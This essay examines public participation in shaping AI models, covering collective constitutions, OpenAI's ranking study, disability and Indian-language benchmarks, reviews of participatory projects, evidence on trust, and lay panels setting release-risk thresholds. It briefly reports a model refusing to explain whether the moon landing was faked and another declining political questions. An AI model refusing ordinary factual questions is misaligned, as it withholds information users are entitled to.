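Suppose that 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one support a statement. Nearly 80 percent of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.475. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent in each. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but a bare majority would have fallen far short. (The full reference is *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).)

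However, the score protects only the groups that the software finds. Blind people would be too few to form their own group, so a statement could pass even if all of them opposed it. In practice, participants were considerate of disabled people, and one of their principles favours answers that are accessible and flexible for them.

The cut-off for including statements had no democratic basis. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a text of similar length. They merged overlapping statements and reworded each one as an instruction to the grader. The final list left out statements that divided the two groups, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A chatbot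 still has to answer questions that involve such disagreements, so leaving them out of the rules means the model has to settle them.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on balanced, objective information and on accessibility, and more often described good behaviour than bad behaviour to avoid.

### What the public's rules changed

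The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models scored within half a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The paper reports that the model with Anthropic's rules was slightly more harmless. Its lead of 22 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess rankings, means that raters would prefer it about 53 percent of the time.

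The model with the public's rules showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But it more often declined to take a view on political opinion questions.

These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well it followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles. Huang and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution, so it is hard to tell how much the bias scores would vary between training runs.

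Many decisions stayed with the researchers, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists them with unusual candour. For example, the team trained both models on the same practice questions, which it calls "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may hardly have applied to those questions. Participants did not rank the principles by importance or say which should take priority when two conflict. They also had no say in whether Anthropic would use the result in a product, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not cover the company's governance.

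The public had considerable influence over the experiment but very little over Claude. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a longer document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic says it sought feedback on the new text from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but mentions no public vote.

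### OpenAI asks about cases instead of rules

People may agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires, so OpenAI asked for judgements on particular answers. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English. They ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

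People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But the ranking model was trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules.

Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, especially those it sets for the whole platform, so the public has the least influence over the rules that matter most for safety. One argument for this is that someone judging a single answer can't see whether a permissive rule would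 allow mass manipulation. But the company still decides how much of that risk is acceptable.

Involving more people doesn't give participants more power. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work, which is useful for the company to know. But surveying only users left out people who avoid Claude because they distrust it.

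### Tests by the people whom AI could harm

Some of the newest projects let affected people help decide what counts as a failure. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes a Microsoft test for harm to disabled people. In workshops, more than 100 disabled people described problems they had met when using AI. Disabled contributors then had "effective veto power" over the categories of harm. The team dropped any category that these contributors did not find meaningful, even if it was easy to measure.

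The test has 175 prompts, and many are ordinary questions. One is how a blind person can cook an egg, and an AI model's advice was to touch the hot pan. About one answer in seven was harmful even when nobody was trying to provoke a bad answer. General safety tests mostly check for slurs, threats and illegal instructions, so they would probably miss advice like this.

Disabled people had a veto over the categories, but a single specialist decided many of the results. Although the raters all had experience of disability, they often disagreed about what was harmful, especially about whether an answer expressed pity. Pairs of raters split on 143 of the 525 answers. A fifth rater, an expert in provoking failures from AI systems, settled these cases and judged 57 of them harmful, nearly half of all the harmful answers in the final count.

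*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of health chatbots in India. Five civil-society organisations advised on topics and standards, and fifteen paid workers then wrote questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam and rated the chatbots' answers. AI judges gave very consistent scores within a narrow range, while the workers were more sensitive to wording, missing information and small factual differences. The workers were not typical patients, though. All were under 37 and used chatbots regularly, and 14 of the 15 had been to university.

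Native speakers can also catch errors that researchers who don't know a language would miss. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) recommends that native speakers write tests of Icelandic, because machine-translated tests can contain faulty language. In a Basque project, about 1,680 volunteers made 12,890 comparisons between AI answers in two weeks, according to *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025). Professionals can contribute too. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) involves editors in shaping a model's behaviour, but warns that participants can end up only supplying data. It argues that people need to understand a system's abilities and limits to take a meaningful part in decisions about its behaviour.

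### How much power participants usually get

Projects like these are easy to admire one at a time, but reviews of the field are less encouraging. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research papers that described participatory AI projects:

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help decide the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
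| Influence the design of the model | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero is partly due to how the reviewers chose the papers. If a community had persuaded researchers to abandon AI, there would probably have been no AI design to publish. The choice of papers is a weaker explanation for the other low figures. Project leaders chose who took part in 74 of the projects, and most of the projects that asked people about their preferences or values did so only once.

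The people with the most at stake are also less likely to take part. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) counted 24 papers that involved people who use a system to make decisions, but only 14 that involved people the system makes decisions about. In a welfare office, the first group would be the caseworkers and the second would be the families.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations use the language of participation to disguise exploitation or decisions they have already made. They point out that millions of people already contribute to AI by labelling images or using websites, often without consent or pay. They contrast this unpaid work and brief consultations with long-term partnerships that benefit both sides. Their argument draws mainly on examples from other fields, such as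 urban planning and international development, so it shows how participation can be misused in this way but not how often this happens in AI.

Practitioners who spoke to Delgado and colleagues mostly accepted that their projects fell short. They blamed managers' targets, short deadlines and uncertain funding. One said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," but argued that this was "better than nothing" and that participants who helped with every decision would have no time for their own lives. Another was "a little jaded" about whether companies would ever change course because of what participants wanted.

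If participants in a workshop find a dangerous fault, it is fair to defend the workshop as "better than nothing", but that is a poor defence if the company then presents the workshop as public consent. As with citizens' panels, a published list of what the organisers rejected would help outsiders tell these cases apart.

### Three routes from participation to trust

Participation could increase trust by improving the research, by making researchers visibly answerable to outsiders, or by making people feel that researchers have treated them fairly. The evidence for each is quite different.

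In AI research, disabled people and native speakers have found problems that standard tests miss, which is good evidence that participants can improve research. According to Irzik and Kurtulmus, more reliable research gives people better grounds for trust. But none of these participatory projects showed that the public trusted the researchers more as a result.

Medicine has better evidence on the effects of public involvement. At international meetings on arthritis research in the early 2000s, patients pointed out that trials were neglecting fatigue, and researchers later agreed to measure it routinely. Patient involvement may also make people more willing to join trials, and joining requires some trust. Joanna Crocker and colleagues (2018) pooled earlier studies in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention in clinical trials* and found that involvement raised the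 odds of enrolling by 16 percent. If 20 percent of those invited would have joined without patient involvement, between 22 and 23 percent would join with it. The increase may not be due to trust alone, because patients also help researchers write clearer leaflets.

Citizen science, in which volunteers collect or analyse data, may not improve participants' attitudes to science. In *Scientific knowledge and attitude change* (2005), Dominique Brossard, Bruce Lewenstein and Rick Bonney studied Americans who monitored nest boxes for an ornithology project. The volunteers learned about birds, but their attitudes to science did not change detectably. People who volunteer for science may already think well of it, which leaves little room for improvement. The same could be true of people who volunteer to test AI.

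There is less evidence on whether visible accountability affects trust. Anthropic's list of judgement calls and OpenAI's account of rejected proposals let outsiders criticise the companies' choices, but neither company reported whether publishing them affected trust. Hendriks and colleagues found that people thought a researcher was more honest after a pledge to publish all data for checking, which suggests that openness helps. In the United States, committees that approve medical research on human subjects must include at least one non-scientist and one member with no other tie to the institution. This is a useful model for AI, but the rule's existence doesn't prove that it makes patients more trusting.

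Some direct evidence from AI projects suggests that people feel more fairly treated when they take part. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, and the system used these models to cast votes on where food should go. Participants thought the process was fairer, and the system also distributed the food more evenly. *The Right to AI* (2025), which compares nine participatory projects, also reports a case in which participants came to trust an algorithm's decisions more and understand them better.

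People can feel fairly treated without having any influence. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students thought the process fairest when they could give their views before the experimenter set their work goals. But students who could speak only after the decision still thought it fairer than students who could not speak at all did. A company could therefore use public participation to win unwarranted trust, by listening politely and changing nothing.

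Any such feeling may also be limited to the people who took part. Anthropic's exercise involved about one in 260,000 American adults. It could affect trust more widely only if other people heard about it and believed that the participants had spoken for people like them. The AI projects described here did not test whether that happens.

### Research that outsiders cannot see

Public participation is hardest in safety research on unreleased models. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and some findings, such as a new way to break into computer networks, would be dangerous to publish. The work is also difficult. Collective Constitutional AI reports that its team doubted it could have trained its models without close help from the method's original developers.

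*ONION* (2025) summarises a proposal for working around this "participatory ceiling" by dividing AI into layers. People can contribute most easily to a particular application, or to the needs of a field such as health care, while the general model underneath is harder to influence. This could work well for a hospital chatbot, but it doesn't help much with loss of control, where the danger may lie in the general model itself.

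Laypeople can learn difficult science if they have enough time and reason to. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how American AIDS activists taught themselves virology and trial design, won seats on research committees and changed how researchers ran trials. The activists who became experts grew more distant from other patients. The process also took years, which is too long for a company that tests a model for a few weeks before release.

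But some of the most important choices don't require technical skill. One is how much risk to accept. Suppose that halting a model that was in fact safe would do an amount of harm F, and that releasing a dangerous one would do an amount M. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, halting does less expected harm when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, i.e. when p > F ÷ (F + M)

If people think a missed danger would be 9 times as bad as a needless halt, they should want a halt whenever the probability of danger, p, is above 10 percent. If they think it would be 99 times as bad, the limit falls to 1 percent. As with the error rates in Snohomish County, researchers can estimate p but have no special authority to judge how bad each mistake would be. A lay panel could set the limit before the tests begin, without seeing any code. Its members could also reject the whole calculation, for instance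 because they think no company should be allowed to impose even a small risk of extinction on people who haven't agreed to it.

A panel could decide other things in the same way, such as which harms researchers must test for, who should hear about a failed test, and how soon. When a decision depends on secret results, a few lay members could see those results under a duty of confidentiality. Britain's fertility regulator, which licenses research on human embryos, is a partial precedent, because the law requires at least half its members to come from outside the professions it regulates. The rest of the public would have to trust the panel's lay members, so it would matter a great deal who chose them and whether they could publish their disagreements.

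A limit on risk also does little good if the company can choose the estimate. A researcher who wanted to release a model could estimate the risk at 0.9 percent instead of 1.1, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the researcher was being honest. The panel would need its own evaluators and some way to make the company stop. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics on major public issues. A company's panel might therefore advise on how to test a model, but a limit on the risk of catastrophe would need to be legally binding.
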